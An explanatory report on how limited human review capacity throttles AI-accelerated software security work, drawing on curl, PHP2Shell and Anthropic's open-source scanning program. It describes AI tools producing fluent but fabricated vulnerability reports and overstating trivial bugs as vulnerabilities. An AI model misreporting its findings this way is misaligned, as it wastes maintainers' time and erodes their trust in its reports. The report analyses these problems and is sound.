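# Human review capacity as the limit on AI-accelerated defense

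## How a finding becomes protection, and where people check it

A software vulnerability is a flaw that an attacker can use to cause harm, such as reading private data or taking over a machine. Ordinary bugs, which only make a program misbehave, are far more common. For decades, specialists searched for vulnerabilities by reading code and running tests, which was slow. Large language models, the AI systems behind chatbots, have sped up the search. *Policy and Disclosure* (Silvanovich, 2026) reports that researchers at Project Zero, a Google team that looks for flaws in widely used products, now find several vulnerabilities a week in targets where they once found a few a year.

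A finding protects people only after someone confirms the flaw, repairs it, checks the repair and installs the corrected program on the machines that run the old one. People still do much of that checking. Review capacity, the number of findings or patches that qualified people can check in a given time, has not kept pace with the number of findings. Medicine has a similar problem because AI tools can propose drug candidates faster than laboratories, hospitals and regulators can assess them. How much review capacity limits defense depends on where in the process the checks occur and how much work each one takes. So does whether defenders can ease the limit only by letting AI tools act without prior approval.

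### From discovery to installation

PHP is an open-source programming language that runs websites, and a small group of maintainers decides what goes into its code. In October 2026 the project fixed two critical flaws, soon nicknamed PHP2Shell, which let an attacker run code on a server without logging in. Constantin (2026), in *PHP2Shell*, put their reach at 70% of websites. Zorz (2026), in *AI-found bugs are expected to rise, and OpenAI has a five-stage response*, reports that the security firm Calif found one flaw with OpenAI's model GPT-5.6 Sol, and that another firm, Wiz, independently found both.

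Someone who finds a vulnerability normally reports it to the maintainers in private. The curl project, which maintains a widely used tool for transferring data over networks, publishes its procedure for handling these reports. A member of the security team first replies to let the reporter know a human has seen the report. The team then investigates the claim, accepts or rejects it, and explains why.

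Triage means deciding whether a report is real, whether it describes a vulnerability, how severe it is and what to do first. Deciding whether a bug is a vulnerability takes more judgment than an outsider might expect. The curl team does not count a small memory leak as a vulnerability, and usually does not count a failure that appears only when another program uses curl in a way that contradicts its documentation, though both may be real bugs. Reporters take low- and medium-severity cases to the public issue tracker, while high and critical ones stay private until a release contains the fix.

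Analysts could once use writing quality to triage vulnerability reports, because a well-written report usually came from a careful reporter, as Ding, Dong and colleagues (2026) point out in *AI Slop and Hallucinations in Vulnerability Assessment*. Language models have destroyed that signal because they write false reports as fluently as true ones. Analysts now have to reconstruct the reasoning behind each claim before they can refute it.

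Triage can also go wrong in the other direction. *PHP says AI review of critical bugs first sparked alarm in August* (Greig, 2026) cites a statement by the PHP Foundation, the nonprofit behind the language. A 2024 security audit found one of the two flaws, but PHP took no action. At the time, nobody knew how to use the flaw for remote code execution, in which an attacker runs their own programs on the server. It received serious attention only in August 2026, after an outside review by AI companies.

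Then someone writes a fix, which was the hard part for PHP. Some possible fixes would have broken existing programs, some might have opened new ways to take a server offline, and some required changes to many extensions that other people maintain. The security team worked by consensus and feared shipping the wrong one. Few developers knew the language's engine well enough to help, and they had other duties, so work stalled and restarted over months.

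A reviewer has to check whether the patch fixes the flaw, whether it breaks anything else, and whether a close variant of the flaw remains. At curl, only the reporter and the security team work on the patch for a severe flaw, in a private copy of the code. They merge it into the public code no more than 48 hours before the release and use that time for final tests and reviews. OpenAI has drawn a five-stage procedure from the PHP response. According to Zorz, it calls for maintainers and their partners to use frontier models at this stage to look for ways around the patch.

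Some organizations learn of the flaw before the public so that they can run their own checks. A distributor, which packages open-source programs for its own users, might adapt the fix to an older version. A hosting company might test a stopgap, and a security vendor might write rules that block the malicious traffic. The curl project sends distributors the patch and a draft of its security advisory no more than seven days before the release. Under OpenAI's plan, the maintainers decide who hears early, and each participant gets only the information its job requires, because even a few details can reveal the flaw.

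PHP released the corrected versions on 21 October 2026, after attacks had begun. *PHP Patches Two Critical RCE Flaws That Were Already Under Attack* (InfoQ, 2026) reports that Amazon recorded an exploitation attempt four days before the release, and *PHP2Shell Patches Land as First Exploitation Attempts Hit Sensors* (Arghire, 2026) reports that several security companies also saw attempts before it. Website operators had to do the last check, and they spent the day working out whether they ran PHP, where to get the update and how to confirm that it was installed. Companies and governments took hundreds of sites offline.

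According to Willis (2025), writing for Project Zero, the chain ends when the user installs the update. The time between a fix's release and its installation is the patch gap. There is often an earlier delay, which Willis calls the upstream patch gap, after the maker of a component has fixed it and before the companies that build on that component add the fix to their products.

A medicine passes through a similar chain. Chemists design a molecule, increasingly with AI tools. Laboratories test it in cells and animals, and then doctors test it in people, usually in three successive phases. A regulator reviews the results before a company may sell it. Even if an AI tool designs the molecule in a week, the later steps take as long as before.

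### The disclosure deadline

Under coordinated disclosure, the person who finds a software flaw tells the maintainers privately and publishes the details only after a fix or a deadline, usually 90 days. Secrecy gives the maintainers time to repair the flaw before attackers learn of it, and the deadline stops the maintainers from putting off the repair.

AI has weakened the case for waiting to publish flaws. Since 2021 Project Zero had allowed vendors 90 days to fix a flaw and users another 30 to install the fix. Silvanovich says it abandoned that rule in November 2026 because several parties, including malicious ones, are now more likely to find the same flaw, and because attackers can work out an exploit from a published patch almost at once. Project Zero now publishes 90 days after reporting a flaw, whether or not a fix exists, with a few exceptions such as flaws already under attack. It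 will cut the period to 60 days in February 2027 and to 30 in January 2028. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, will allow shorter periods from January 2027, with 30 days for high- and critical-severity flaws and 45 for the rest, according to its *Updating our coordinated vulnerability disclosure policy timelines* (2026).

Shortening a disclosure deadline does not add reviewers. Vendors warned Project Zero that their staff might fix flaws that have a deadline before more serious flaws that don't, and that vendors who see no way to meet the deadlines might stop trying. The team is therefore moving to shorter deadlines in stages. Anthropic commits to agreeing on a sustainable pace with a project's maintainers before sending them a large batch of findings, and its new deadlines do not cover AI findings that no person has reviewed. Anthropic also acknowledges that some serious flaws it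 reported have gone unpublished past the old 90-day deadline.

Project Zero's publication dates no longer depend on a human judgment about whether a flaw has been fixed. Its researchers used to settle that question with each vendor, often over several exchanges per report, which was becoming unmanageable with several findings a week. They will still track fixes.

### The arithmetic of review

Whether a team keeps up depends on one ratio:

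load = (reports per week × hours per report) ÷ reviewers' available hours per week

A volunteer team with 20 hours a week for security reports can handle five a week if each takes four hours. If six arrive every week, the load is 1.2 times the team's capacity, and the backlog grows by one report a week, reaching 52 after a year.

A load just under 1 sounds safe and is not. Reports arrive in clumps, and some take far longer than others. Hours that go unused in a quiet week do not come back in a busy one. The simplest model in queueing theory, the mathematics of waiting lines, assumes that reports arrive at random, that review times vary widely around their average, and that the team works on one report at a time. The average wait before anyone starts on a report is then the average review time multiplied by load ÷ (1 − load). For the volunteers, four hours of work takes a fifth of a calendar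 week, which gives these waits:

| Reports per week | Load | Average wait before review starts |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.60 | 0.3 weeks |
| 4 | 0.80 | 0.8 weeks |
| 4.5 | 0.90 | 1.8 weeks |
| 4.75 | 0.95 | 3.8 weeks |
| 4.95 | 0.99 | 19.8 weeks |
| 6 | 1.20 | grows without limit |

When the number of reports rises from 4.5 to 4.95 a week, the workload grows by a tenth, but the average wait becomes eleven times as long. At a load of 0.99, the average report waits past a 90-day deadline before anyone opens it. At 0.95, the average wait takes up most of a 30-day deadline. In practice, teams reduce some of this delay by taking urgent reports first, which makes all the other reports wait longer.

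The formula also suggests three remedies: a team can receive fewer reports, spend less time on each, or find more hours. A reproducer, a small program or input that makes the reported failure happen, reduces the time spent on each report because the reviewer can run it to see whether the failure occurs.

### A $315 scan and a $128,000 bill

Daniel Stenberg, who founded and leads curl, cites an example from a security vendor in his slides of 6 October, *High volume AI vulnerability reports* (Stenberg, 2026). According to the vendor, Contrast Security, an AI scan of a large application cost $315 in fees and produced 3,560 findings, which cost $128,000 in labor to review.

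The figure comes from Contrast Security's *The Hidden Cost of AI Security Scanners*, an undated post on the company's site. The website Security Boulevard carried a copy under the same title in May 2026 (Milstein, 2026). By August, a longer Contrast report included the numbers, but with 2 million lines of code instead of 1.8 million, according to the summary in *AI AppSec tools agree on just 5% of security findings* (Markovic, 2026).

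Contrast ran the scan on one of its own applications with Claude Sonnet 4.6, an Anthropic model, in a deliberately simple set-up. It took seven hours. For the labor the company assumed half an hour per finding and an engineer who costs $72 an hour:

3,560 findings × 0.5 hours × $72 = $128,160

That is 1,780 hours, most of a working year for one person. The figure is a projection, since Contrast did not time anyone reading all 3,560 findings, and it concedes that many were not worth reading. If its engineers had read only the 1,000 that the scanner rated high-severity, the same calculation would give a cost of $36,000.

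Contrast Security sells a product that monitors running applications and blocks attacks as they happen. Its marketing page, *Mythos finds the flaw. Contrast stops the exploit*, presents that product as a better answer to AI-built attacks than more AI scanning. The product looks best when compared with a cheap scanner that has no step for filtering out its own errors.

Still, half an hour is short compared with Stenberg's own estimate for curl. He says triage takes hours to days per issue, and longer for better reports. One of Contrast's false alarms shows why triage takes time. The scanner flagged a database query as critical because the code assembled it from text, a common way for attackers to insert their own commands. An engineer had to trace where the text came from, and it turned out to be a constant in the program that no user could change.

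In its second experiment, Contrast used several specialized AI agents, each looking for one class of flaw and tracing how data moved through the program. From a partial run, the company estimated that a full scan would cost $43,000 to $107,000 in fees, or $65,000 to $150,000 with triage included. The difference between those ranges implies only about $22,000 to $43,000 of human work, a third or less of the original figure, though Contrast concludes that smarter scanning merely shifts the cost around. The reduction helps a team with money but no spare engineers, because it can buy computing time more easily than it can hire people who know the code. It does less for a volunteer project, which has neither money nor spare engineers.

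### Why the slowest step governs

Contrast's scan took seven hours, and reading the results would take 1,780 hours. An instant scan would cut the combined time by less than half a percent. When each step waits for the one before, the slowest step limits how many flaws are repaired each month. Speeding up an earlier step lengthens the queue for the slowest one.

Speeding up the slowest step makes another step the limit. Markovic reports that the applications Contrast monitors have an average of 22 high- or critical-severity flaws in code written in-house, and that their owners fix 3.4 vulnerabilities per application a month. If triaging the 3,560 findings took no time and one in a hundred proved real, developers working at that rate would still need more than ten months to fix those 36 flaws. Nobody outside the company would be safer until the fixes shipped.

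The slowest step varies from case to case. Stenberg finds that once the curl team has confirmed a flaw, the fix is usually quick. For the PHP team, the fix was the slow step. For many operators of old software, it is installing the fix. Log4Shell, a flaw that became notorious in 2021, is still widespread in Contrast's data.

The number of findings is therefore a poor measure of safety. *AI-generated code, AI-generated findings, and the verification bottleneck*, from the security consultancy SRLabs, lists what has to follow a finding in open-source software: maintainers accept the report, someone merges a fix, a release includes it, and downstream projects adopt the release. In February 2026, Joe Malcolm checked three flaws that Anthropic had presented as examples from more than 500 findings, and reported on a security mailing list that two of the fixes did not appear to have reached a release.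 SRLabs describes security as a chain of verification limited by human capacity, but leaves open whether reliable machine-written patches could shift the bottleneck.

### Two senses of autonomy

If people are the slow step, an obvious remedy is to make the tools more autonomous. Autonomy can mean working independently, as when an AI agent (a system that plans and carries out many steps by itself towards a goal) searches code for hours without help. It can also mean having permission to change a system without a person approving the change first.

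Contrast's scanner worked alone for seven hours and had no authority at all, since every one of its findings went to a person. A simple rule that blocks suspicious traffic plans nothing and still acts on its own thousands of times a day. Greater independence on its own tends to add to the reviewers' load, because the tool produces more for them to read. Only a change in authority takes a person out of the path. There are roughly four degrees of it:

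1. The tool suggests and a person checks everything. The load formula applies in full.
2. The tool filters and a person sees a selection. Fewer reports reach the reviewers, who may never learn of a real flaw that the tool threw away.
3. The tool acts and a person can reverse it. It might switch off a vulnerable feature, which the operator can switch on again. Review moves to after the event, and the harm done in between may not be reversible.
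4. The tool acts with no routine check. People hear of it when something breaks, or from an occasional audit.

The software company Elastic already uses AI to filter vulnerability reports. Its bug bounty program, which pays outsiders for finding vulnerabilities, received over 1,390 reports in the first half of 2026, more than in the previous two years combined. The AI system triages a typical report for about $2, and it agreed with Elastic's engineers 85% of the time in a test on 764 reports whose outcomes Elastic already knew. At that rate, it would disagree with the engineers on some 200 of the half-year's reports. How much this matters depends on the type of error, since a false alarm takes up some of an engineer's time, while a wrongly rejected report leaves a real flaw open.

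Contrast got much less out of filtering. It had three AI models vote on 523 findings from its scans. They confirmed 14.9% and marked 57% for further analysis, so more than two thirds still needed a person. When engineers checked the findings the panel had passed, half were false. Contrast therefore argues against letting a tool apply its fixes automatically, since many of them would change code that already worked. This objection is strong for scanners of that quality, but weaker for a tool that can demonstrate each flaw with a reproducer.

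A tool can have different degrees of authority at different steps, such as filtering reports but only suggesting patches. Its authority can also change while the tool stays the same. Zorz describes an end state, sketched by OpenAI, in which a scanner continuously searches the whole internet and, when it finds a vulnerable site, either alerts the owner or patches the system itself. The search is the same either way, but an owner who gets an alert still has to read it and install the fix. With automatic patching, the kind of repair that PHP's maintainers argued over for months could be installed on a machine whose owner has never heard of the flaw.

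## curl: a small team and a growing number of reports

curl is a data-transfer tool that programmers also build into other software as a library called libcurl, so it runs in phones, cars, televisions, printers and game consoles as well as on servers. Stenberg (2026) puts the number of installations at perhaps thirty billion in *The pressure*. The code is about 176,000 lines of C, a language in which a small memory-handling mistake can let an attacker in. No company or foundation owns the project, but some companies pay for support, which lets Stenberg and some of the other maintainers work on it full time.

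Seven people, all experienced maintainers, check curl's vulnerability reports. *From suspicion to published curl CVE* (Stenberg, 2025) lists them, and Stenberg's 2026 slides show the same seven. Stenberg works on curl about 50 hours a week, but wrote in a July 2025 post, *Death by a thousand slops*, that the others might have only three hours a week for it.

### One report, from arrival to release

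Reports arrive on HackerOne, which companies and open-source projects use to receive them. Someone on the team usually answers within an hour. Several members then read the code and the relevant protocol documents, try to reproduce the failure and question the reporter, which takes between a few hours and several days. Most reports are closed at this stage, and some of those move to the public tracker as ordinary bugs. For the first 477 reports, from April 2019 to late 2024, Stenberg gives a median of 36 hours from filing until the team was confident that it had a security problem.

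A confirmed flaw then needs a severity rating. Stenberg finds this at least as hard as confirming the flaw, because reporters tend to rate their findings several degrees more severe than the team does. The team and the reporter work out a first patch, partly to test whether they have understood the bug. Someone searches the project's history for the change that introduced it, so that users can tell which versions contain it. All of this goes into a security advisory, a public description of the flaw and its consequences. The project takes only moments to assign its own CVE, the public identifier for a confirmed vulnerability. Users get the fix in curl's next release, which normally comes within eight weeks.

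### Fabricated reports, then accurate ones

curl started its first real bug bounty in April 2019. Over the next five and a half years it received about six reports a month. The team confirmed 15.4% of them as vulnerabilities and found ordinary bugs in another 19.4%. The remaining two thirds described nothing wrong, but a few minutes were usually enough to reject one of those.

From the second half of 2024, curl began to receive many bad reports from people who had asked a language model to find a flaw and submitted its answer, often a long, fluent description of a memory error that did not exist. By July 2025 such reports made up about a fifth of submissions, and only about 5% of the year's reports had turned out to be vulnerabilities. The project had begun banning the senders immediately in May (Willison, 2025), but they could open new accounts.

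AI tools also produced good results that year when the people running them worked with the maintainers. In October 2025 the team finished reviewing 809 possible problems reported by two AI scanners, ZeroPath and Aisle. About 15% were real problems that the team fixed, according to Stenberg's weekly email of 17 October.

The fabricated reports kept coming through the bounty program. *AI Bug Reports Are Drowning Open Source*, a 2026 blog post, counts twenty reports in 21 days shortly before the project stopped offering rewards. Seven came within 16 hours, and none described a vulnerability. The bounty ended on 31 January 2026, after paying out more than $100,000 and bringing in 87 confirmed vulnerabilities. One reason Stenberg gave in *The end of the curl bug-bounty* was that fewer than 5% of reports had been confirmed since the start of 2025.

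The project moved its reporting to GitHub, which hosts its code. According to Stenberg's email of 27 February, it received only eight reports there in a month, one of them a real vulnerability. But GitHub's reporting system lacked features the team relied on, such as comments hidden from the reporter and a way to publish rejected reports. On 1 March the team went back to HackerOne, still offering no rewards, as Stenberg explained in *curl security moves again*.

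The reports after that were much better. Stenberg (2026) wrote in *High-Quality Chaos* that by April fabricated reports had stopped being a problem and the confirmation rate had recovered to 15 or 16%. Nearly every report showed signs of AI use. Reports were also arriving at twice the 2025 rate, and in late May the team was getting more than one a day, four to five times as many as in 2024.

In April, Stenberg forecast that curl would publish about 50 vulnerabilities in 2026. He raised the forecast to 60 in early June and to more than 70 a week later. Stenberg (2026) wrote that the team had confirmed 81 by mid-November, nearly as many as during the entire bounty program. In June he apologized to other developers for not reviewing their changes, because the reports had taken up his time. His wife had told him for the first time that she worried about his working hours.

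The curl project accepted no vulnerability reports from 1 July to 3 August. A month after it reopened, it again had a long queue, mostly from Aisle. Stenberg wrote in an email on 5 September that the team had stopped assessing reports for a few days to get a release out. In mid-October the rate of new reports jumped to about ten a day for most of a week. Stenberg's email of 24 October describes a week spent answering, fixing and dismissing them, and a decision to handle all low- and medium-severity flaws in public from 26 October.

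### Why an accurate report takes longer

A false report needs no more work once someone has refuted it, though that can take hours if the report is long and well argued. When a report is accurate, the maintainers have to rate the severity, write a patch, search the project's history and write an advisory.

Far more reports now lead to a repair. In the bounty's first five and a half years, about 35% of reports described a vulnerability or an ordinary bug. In 2026 the share has been near 58%, with roughly 15% vulnerabilities and 43% ordinary bugs. Reports have also increased from six a month to one a day, so repairs have risen from about two a month to about seventeen.

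Better reproducers shorten the first step. Stenberg says in *"ignore the slop"*, a post from October 2026, that building one used to be a hard part of a reporter's work and now takes a prompt or two. But the text around the reproducer has become worse, with reports that run to hundreds of lines and repeat themselves. The models are still bad at telling a bug from a vulnerability, and they also try combinations of settings that no real program is likely to use. Someone who knows curl well has to decide whether a result from such a combination could ever hurt a user.

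Even a decision not to issue a CVE can take months to settle. In December 2025 the team fixed a bug in how curl checks a website's certificate when the site's name begins with a dot, but judged an attack too unlikely to warrant a CVE. The reporter appealed, and MITRE, which rules on such disputes, contacted the team about the case in February, May and June before agreeing with the team's decision.

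Readers often advise Stenberg to ignore reports written with AI. He answers that the flaws are real no matter who or what found them, and that leaving them open would betray curl's users. He has also considered dismissing all low-severity flaws, but the CVE program's appeals process rules that out, because someone else would then issue the identifier and the work would come back to the team.

### The load in October

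Stenberg's figures from July 2025 are enough to apply the load formula roughly. Each report occupied three or four people for half an hour to three hours each, so it took 1.5 to 12 person-hours. If Stenberg spent all of his 50 hours a week on reports and the other six members spent three hours each, the team would have 68 hours a week for reports.

| Period | Reports per week | Hours of work | Load |
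|---|---|---|---|
| 2019–2024 | 1.4 | 2–17 | 0.03–0.2 |
| September 2025 | 3.5 | 5–42 | 0.1–0.6 |
| May 2026 | 7 | 11–84 | 0.2–1.2 |
| Mid-October 2026 | 70 | 105–840 | 1.5–12 |

October is the only period when the load exceeds 1 even on the lowest estimate. The 68 hours are a guess, and are too low if other members now work on curl full time. The estimates of hours per report are probably too low as well, because they come from a year when most reports were false.

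This can be checked against May 2026, when Stenberg was spending almost all his days on reports, at slightly more than one a day. That works out to six or seven hours of his own time per report, including patches and advisories. At seven hours each, October's rate meant 490 hours of work a week, about seven times what the team had. Duplicates would reduce the total somewhat, because researchers with similar tools often find the same flaw.

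A burst like this takes far longer to clear than it lasts. At a cautious four hours per report, one week at the October rate creates 280 hours of work. The team can do 68 of them that week, and the remaining 212 would fill another three weeks even if no new reports arrived. If eight more reports arrive each week, as they did in the week before 21 November, they take up 32 of the team's 68 weekly hours, and the backlog lasts almost six weeks.

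### What Anthropic found in curl

In April 2026 Anthropic withheld its new model, Mythos, from the public because it was so good at finding security flaws. Stenberg accepted an offer of access through the Linux Foundation, a nonprofit that supports open-source projects. He never received it, but someone else ran the scan for him. The report arrived on 6 May and listed five "confirmed" vulnerabilities. After several hours of work, the security team agreed that one was a vulnerability and rated its severity low. Three of the others were shortcomings that curl's documentation already describes, and one was an ordinary bug. The report also described about twenty bugs that it did not class as vulnerabilities, and almost all of them were real.

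In *Mythos finds a curl vulnerability*, Stenberg concluded that the excitement about Mythos was mainly marketing. He saw no sign that it found more problems, or more advanced ones, than earlier AI tools, which had led to 200 to 300 fixes in curl over the previous eight to ten months. He acknowledged that the earlier tools had had easier bugs to find and that results from one project are limited evidence about others. A month later, an engineer from the security firm Trail of Bits spent a week on curl in cooperation with OpenAI. This work found 22 issues, again including one vulnerability.

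On 15 September, Luna Tong of Anthropic reported CVE-2026-92392, the first flaw the curl team had rated high severity since October 2023. It is a use-after-free, in which a program keeps using memory it has released. The attack needs a victim who uploads a file to a malicious server. The server pauses the upload and cancels it, and curl keeps a pointer to memory it has released. When curl shuts the connection down, the server can fill that memory with its own data, and curl treats part of the data as the address of code to run. Stenberg, in *A UAF turned RCE*, considers a successful attack unlikely because the upload must be about the right size and the attacker must know a good deal about the victim's system. A crash is more likely.

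The report included a complete test environment for reproducing the attack, and the team confirmed the flaw within hours despite already having a long queue. It moved the next release forward by two weeks and shipped the fix on 14 October, 29 days after the report, along with fixes for 21 less severe vulnerabilities. If the team had ignored AI findings, the flaw would have remained for anyone with similar tools to discover. The Mythos report in May had stated that curl contained no memory-safety vulnerabilities, a class that includes use-after-free flaws like this one. If the flaw was already in the code in May, that scan missed it.

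The find persuaded the project to join OSS Scanner, the program behind it, in which Anthropic scans important open-source software on its own machines. On 5 November an automated email announced 45 vulnerabilities in curl, 44 of them low and one medium. Stenberg (2026), in *curl on OSS-Scanner*, gives the team's verdicts:

| Verdict | Findings | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Vulnerability, all rated low | 5 | 11% |
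| Ordinary bug | 36 | 80% |
| Not a bug | 3 | 7% |
| Completely wrong | 1 | 2% |

The email called the scanner's findings vulnerabilities. Of those findings, 91% described a real fault, but 11% were vulnerabilities. Part of the gap arose because curl had recently raised its threshold for calling something a low-severity vulnerability.

At the lowest estimate of 1.5 hours each, assessing 45 findings takes 68 hours, which is all the time the team has in a week. Stenberg also spent time turning the files into public reports, which he released over several days to avoid overloading his colleagues. Some of the suggested patches were almost right, but more often a person had to work through an overlong report and write the fix. Eleven problems were still open on 18 November. The patch suggested for the finding that was completely wrong would have created the vulnerability the finding described,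 and a tool with permission to apply its own patches would have made that change to curl.

Users had never run into most of the 45 problems. Stenberg wrote that the project might reconsider taking part if the findings stayed this trivial. A second batch of 25, all rated low, arrived in the first week of December. Stenberg wrote in an email on 5 December that the team had put it aside until after the release due on 9 December, for which it already had 19 CVEs to publish.

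### What each response saved and risked

The project risked losing skilled researchers who work for money when it ended the bounty. The most successful had earned $29,620 from 25 flaws. The number of real findings rose anyway, because AI tools had made them much easier to produce. It is less clear whether ending the bounty stopped the fabricated reports, because the project changed platforms at the same time, the models were improving, and new reports came in as soon as HackerOne reopened.

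Some evidence from elsewhere suggests that money mattered. According to Computing's *Bug bounty platforms battle rise in AI-slop reports*, submissions to Bugcrowd, a platform for paid bounty programs, more than quadrupled over three weeks in March, and most were false or of low quality. Reports to curl improved that same month.

The July pause gave the maintainers a rest and time for work that the reports had pushed aside. In *curl summer of bliss*, Stenberg (2026) announced that the team would not read even emergency reports until August, unless the sender had a paid support contract. The CVE program's rules require an answer within 72 hours for some critical flaws, but no such case came up. The backlog that the team feared did not appear either. According to Stenberg's August emails, the team received seven reports in the first week, one of them a low-severity vulnerability.

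None of this is strong evidence that a pause is safe. Stenberg (2026) wrote in *What the bliss taught us* that "We don't know yet" whether attackers had gained an advantage, though he would be surprised if they had. An attacker who found a flaw in July had no reason to tell anyone. A month without a severe report was also normal for a project that had not published a high-severity flaw since October 2023. CVE-2026-92392 came six weeks after the pause ended. If Anthropic had found it on 1 July and waited for the form to reopen, the curl team would not have learned of it for 33 days. The pause also pushed the next release back by two weeks, delaying any fixes already in the code.

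Handling minor vulnerabilities in public lets more people share the work, although Stenberg (2026) concedes in *Do minor curl vulnerabilities in the open* that it does not reduce the work per report. Anyone can now argue about whether an issue is a vulnerability, propose a fix or correct an advisory. Whenever curl publishes fixes, researchers use AI tools to look for similar mistakes that the team overlooked, and Stenberg hopes they will now do so before the release.

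Attackers can now read the same discussions and learn of a flaw before a fix exists. Stenberg (2026) explains in *Scrutinize our assessments* that a flaw's entry in the CVE database appears only on release day, which may be several weeks after the details become public in curl's tracker. Under the old procedure, fixes for minor flaws also went into the public code early, but without any mention of security, so an attacker had to recognize them as security fixes.

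Keeping severe flaws private limits the damage, as long as reporters can tell which ones are severe. Stenberg thinks they can, or at least that they rarely understate a flaw's severity. Over the last few years, the team could quickly rate more than 90% of submissions below high severity.

The new policy brought in help. By late November the project had merged code from over 200 people in 2026, more than in any earlier year, and five newcomers had made ten or more changes each. Stenberg credits the larger number of public issues, which give newcomers somewhere to start, and the AI tools that many of them use. He also spends more of his time reviewing their work. When a newcomer writes a fix, the team no longer has to write it but still has to review it. Review capacity grows only if some newcomers stay long enough to review other people's changes.

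The project has also started to limit its review work. Since October a contributor may have only two proposed changes open at once, whether or not AI helped to write them. Each time the stricter definition of a low-severity vulnerability excludes a report, the team has one less advisory to publish, and security teams around the world don't have to react to a flaw that would never have hurt anyone. The team may dismiss a flaw that an attacker later finds a use for, but others can object in public and ask for a new assessment.

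In December 2026, people still approved every contribution to curl, and no tool had permission to do so. Stenberg (2026), in *A human in control*, argues that human reviewers are much better than AI ones at keeping a change in line with curl's design, and that he makes better decisions because he knows most of the code himself. When people have no more objections to a complicated change, a bot often finds another problem or two, and most are worth fixing. This improves the code, but a person has to consider each additional remark.

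### How typical curl is

HackerOne found that curl's reports rose sharply in 2025, while reports to other open-source projects that paid bounties, such as Ruby, Node.js and Rails, stayed flat or fell slightly.

In April 2026, Stenberg asked on Mastodon whether other projects had seen the same rise in good AI-assisted reports as curl. Respondents from 27 projects said yes, including Firefox, Python, Git and the Linux kernel. People with something to complain about are more likely to answer such a question, but the kernel's figures are even more extreme than curl's. Its security mailing list received two or three reports a week in 2024 and five to ten a day in March 2026. In May, Linux creator Linus Torvalds complained that duplicates had made the list almost unmanageable.

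In Axios' *AI agents spam the volunteers securing open-source software* (2026), Christopher Robinson of the Open Source Security Foundation, an industry group, says a popular project used to get two or three reports a week and a less popular one about one a month. He says some now get hundreds at once, each taking two to eight hours to handle. These are one person's estimates, though the range fits the six or seven hours per report that Stenberg's workload in May implies. In June, the foundation and the Linux Foundation began a broader survey of maintainers and organizations. Linux Foundation Research's *AI Security Survey* (2026) asks about their preparedness and the risks that AI has introduced.

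Several other bounty programs have stopped paying or narrowed what they accept. Nextcloud, which makes software for storing and sharing files, suspended its rewards in April because it was receiving so many invalid AI reports. It now accepts only findings that the sender has checked by hand and can prove with screenshots, according to heise online's *Due to AI*. Google stopped accepting AI-generated submissions to its open-source reward program in March.

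The Internet Bug Bounty, the donation-funded program that had paid curl's rewards, closed to new submissions at the end of March for a different reason. HackerOne, which runs the program, said the balance between findings and open-source projects' capacity to fix them had shifted, as quoted in Slashdot's *Internet Bug Bounty Pauses Payouts, Citing 'Expanding Discovery' From AI-Assisted Research*. Node.js, software that runs JavaScript programs on servers, had relied on that money and has no budget of its own for rewards. The project no longer pays researchers but still triages their reports, according to Node.js' *discontinuing security bug bounties*.

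## Anthropic's open-source scans: when the finder runs out of reviewers

The 45 findings that reached curl in November came from a much larger program. Anthropic launched Project Glasswing on 7 April 2026 to let defenders use Mythos before similarly capable models became widely available. It gave access to about fifty partners, which build or maintain software the internet depends on, so they could search their own code. Anthropic also used the model to scan more than 1,000 open-source projects itself. Outsiders can follow only the open-source part of the program. KIberblick's *Glasswing* (2026), a German analysis of the program, notes that Anthropic's public counts leave out flaws that partners find and quietly patch in their own products.

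Six weeks after the launch, Anthropic's 22 May update, *Project Glasswing* (2026), reported that finding flaws was no longer the hard part and that progress now depended on how fast people could verify, report and patch them.

### How Anthropic checks a finding

The models produce candidates, which Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) defines as distinct crashes or suspected vulnerabilities that no one has triaged yet. The candidates counted are therefore guesses, though mostly good ones.

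Six outside security firms do nearly all of the checking, and Anthropic's own staff do a little. A reviewer first reproduces the flaw and reassesses its severity. If the flaw is real, the reviewer looks for an existing fix, so that maintainers don't get reports of flaws they have already repaired. Then someone writes a detailed report. Under Anthropic's current policy, *Coordinated vulnerability disclosure for Claude-discovered vulnerabilities*, reports must also be clearly labeled as coming from AI and should include a suggested patch if the tools have produced one.

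When maintainers ask for the raw output, Anthropic sends it without an independent check. Most of the reports the program had sent by 22 May (1,129 of 1,596) went out this way.

### Where the findings stopped in May

By 22 May the models had produced 23,019 candidates. Anthropic gave a breakdown for those that Mythos itself had rated high or critical:

| Stage | Findings | Share of the stage before |
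|---|---|---|
| Rated high or critical by the model | 6,202 | 27% |
| Checked by a person | 1,752 | 28% |
| Real | 1,587 | 91% |
| Confirmed as high or critical | 1,094 | 69% |
| Reported to maintainers | 530 | see below |
| Patched | 75 | 14% |

The drop from 6,202 to 1,752 reflects only the reviewers' limited time, since nobody had checked the other 4,450 findings. The next two drops reflect the model's accuracy, as reviewers rejected 165 of the findings they checked and judged another 493 to be real but less severe than the model had rated them. Anthropic applied the share confirmed as high or critical to all 6,202 findings and estimated that the scans it had already run would yield nearly 3,900 serious flaws. That estimate assumes that the unchecked findings are about as likely to be confirmed as the checked ones.

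Not all of the 530 serious flaws that Anthropic reported were among the 1,094 confirmed ones. It sent about 175 without human review, at the maintainers' request, with severity rated only by the model. People had assessed the other 355 or so. Anthropic had yet to report another 827 confirmed flaws, more than twice as many as it had reported after review.

Anthropic gave three reasons why maintainers had patched only 75. Most reports were still well inside the 90-day window, so it expected many more patches soon. It was probably also missing some patches, because maintainers often fix a flaw without publishing an advisory, and Anthropic has to search for those fixes with Claude. Finally, it acknowledged that its reports were adding to the load on overworked maintainers. Several had told Anthropic that they were severely short of capacity, and some had asked it to slow down because they needed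 more time to design patches.

Later counts allow a check on the first reason. The 90-day window for every report sent by 22 May had closed by 20 August. On 2 November, Anthropic knew of 629 patches for all the reports it had ever sent. Even if all of those patches were for the 1,596 reports sent by 22 May, they would have covered only about two in five. Some of the rest were probably duplicates or bugs the maintainers did not think worth fixing. Still, even with more time, there were far fewer patches than reports.

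Anthropic also reported that serious flaws found by Mythos took two weeks to patch on average. If that average covers only flaws that already had a patch, it leaves out slower ones that are still unpatched.

### The backlog

Anthropic (2026) publishes running totals on a disclosure dashboard, last updated on 2 November. The May figures in the table below come from three other sources. SecurityWeek's *Anthropic* gives the numbers of reviewed and confirmed findings. Garrity (2026), in *Observations on Anthropic’s Vulnerability Disclosure Ledger*, separates the reports that people had validated from those they had not. Coopersmith (2026), in *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard*, a message to a security mailing list, quotes the dashboard from its first day. The monthly averages are calculated by simple division.

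| All severities | 22 May | 2 November | Added per month |
|---|---|---|---|
| Candidates | 23,019 | 37,966 | 2,800 |
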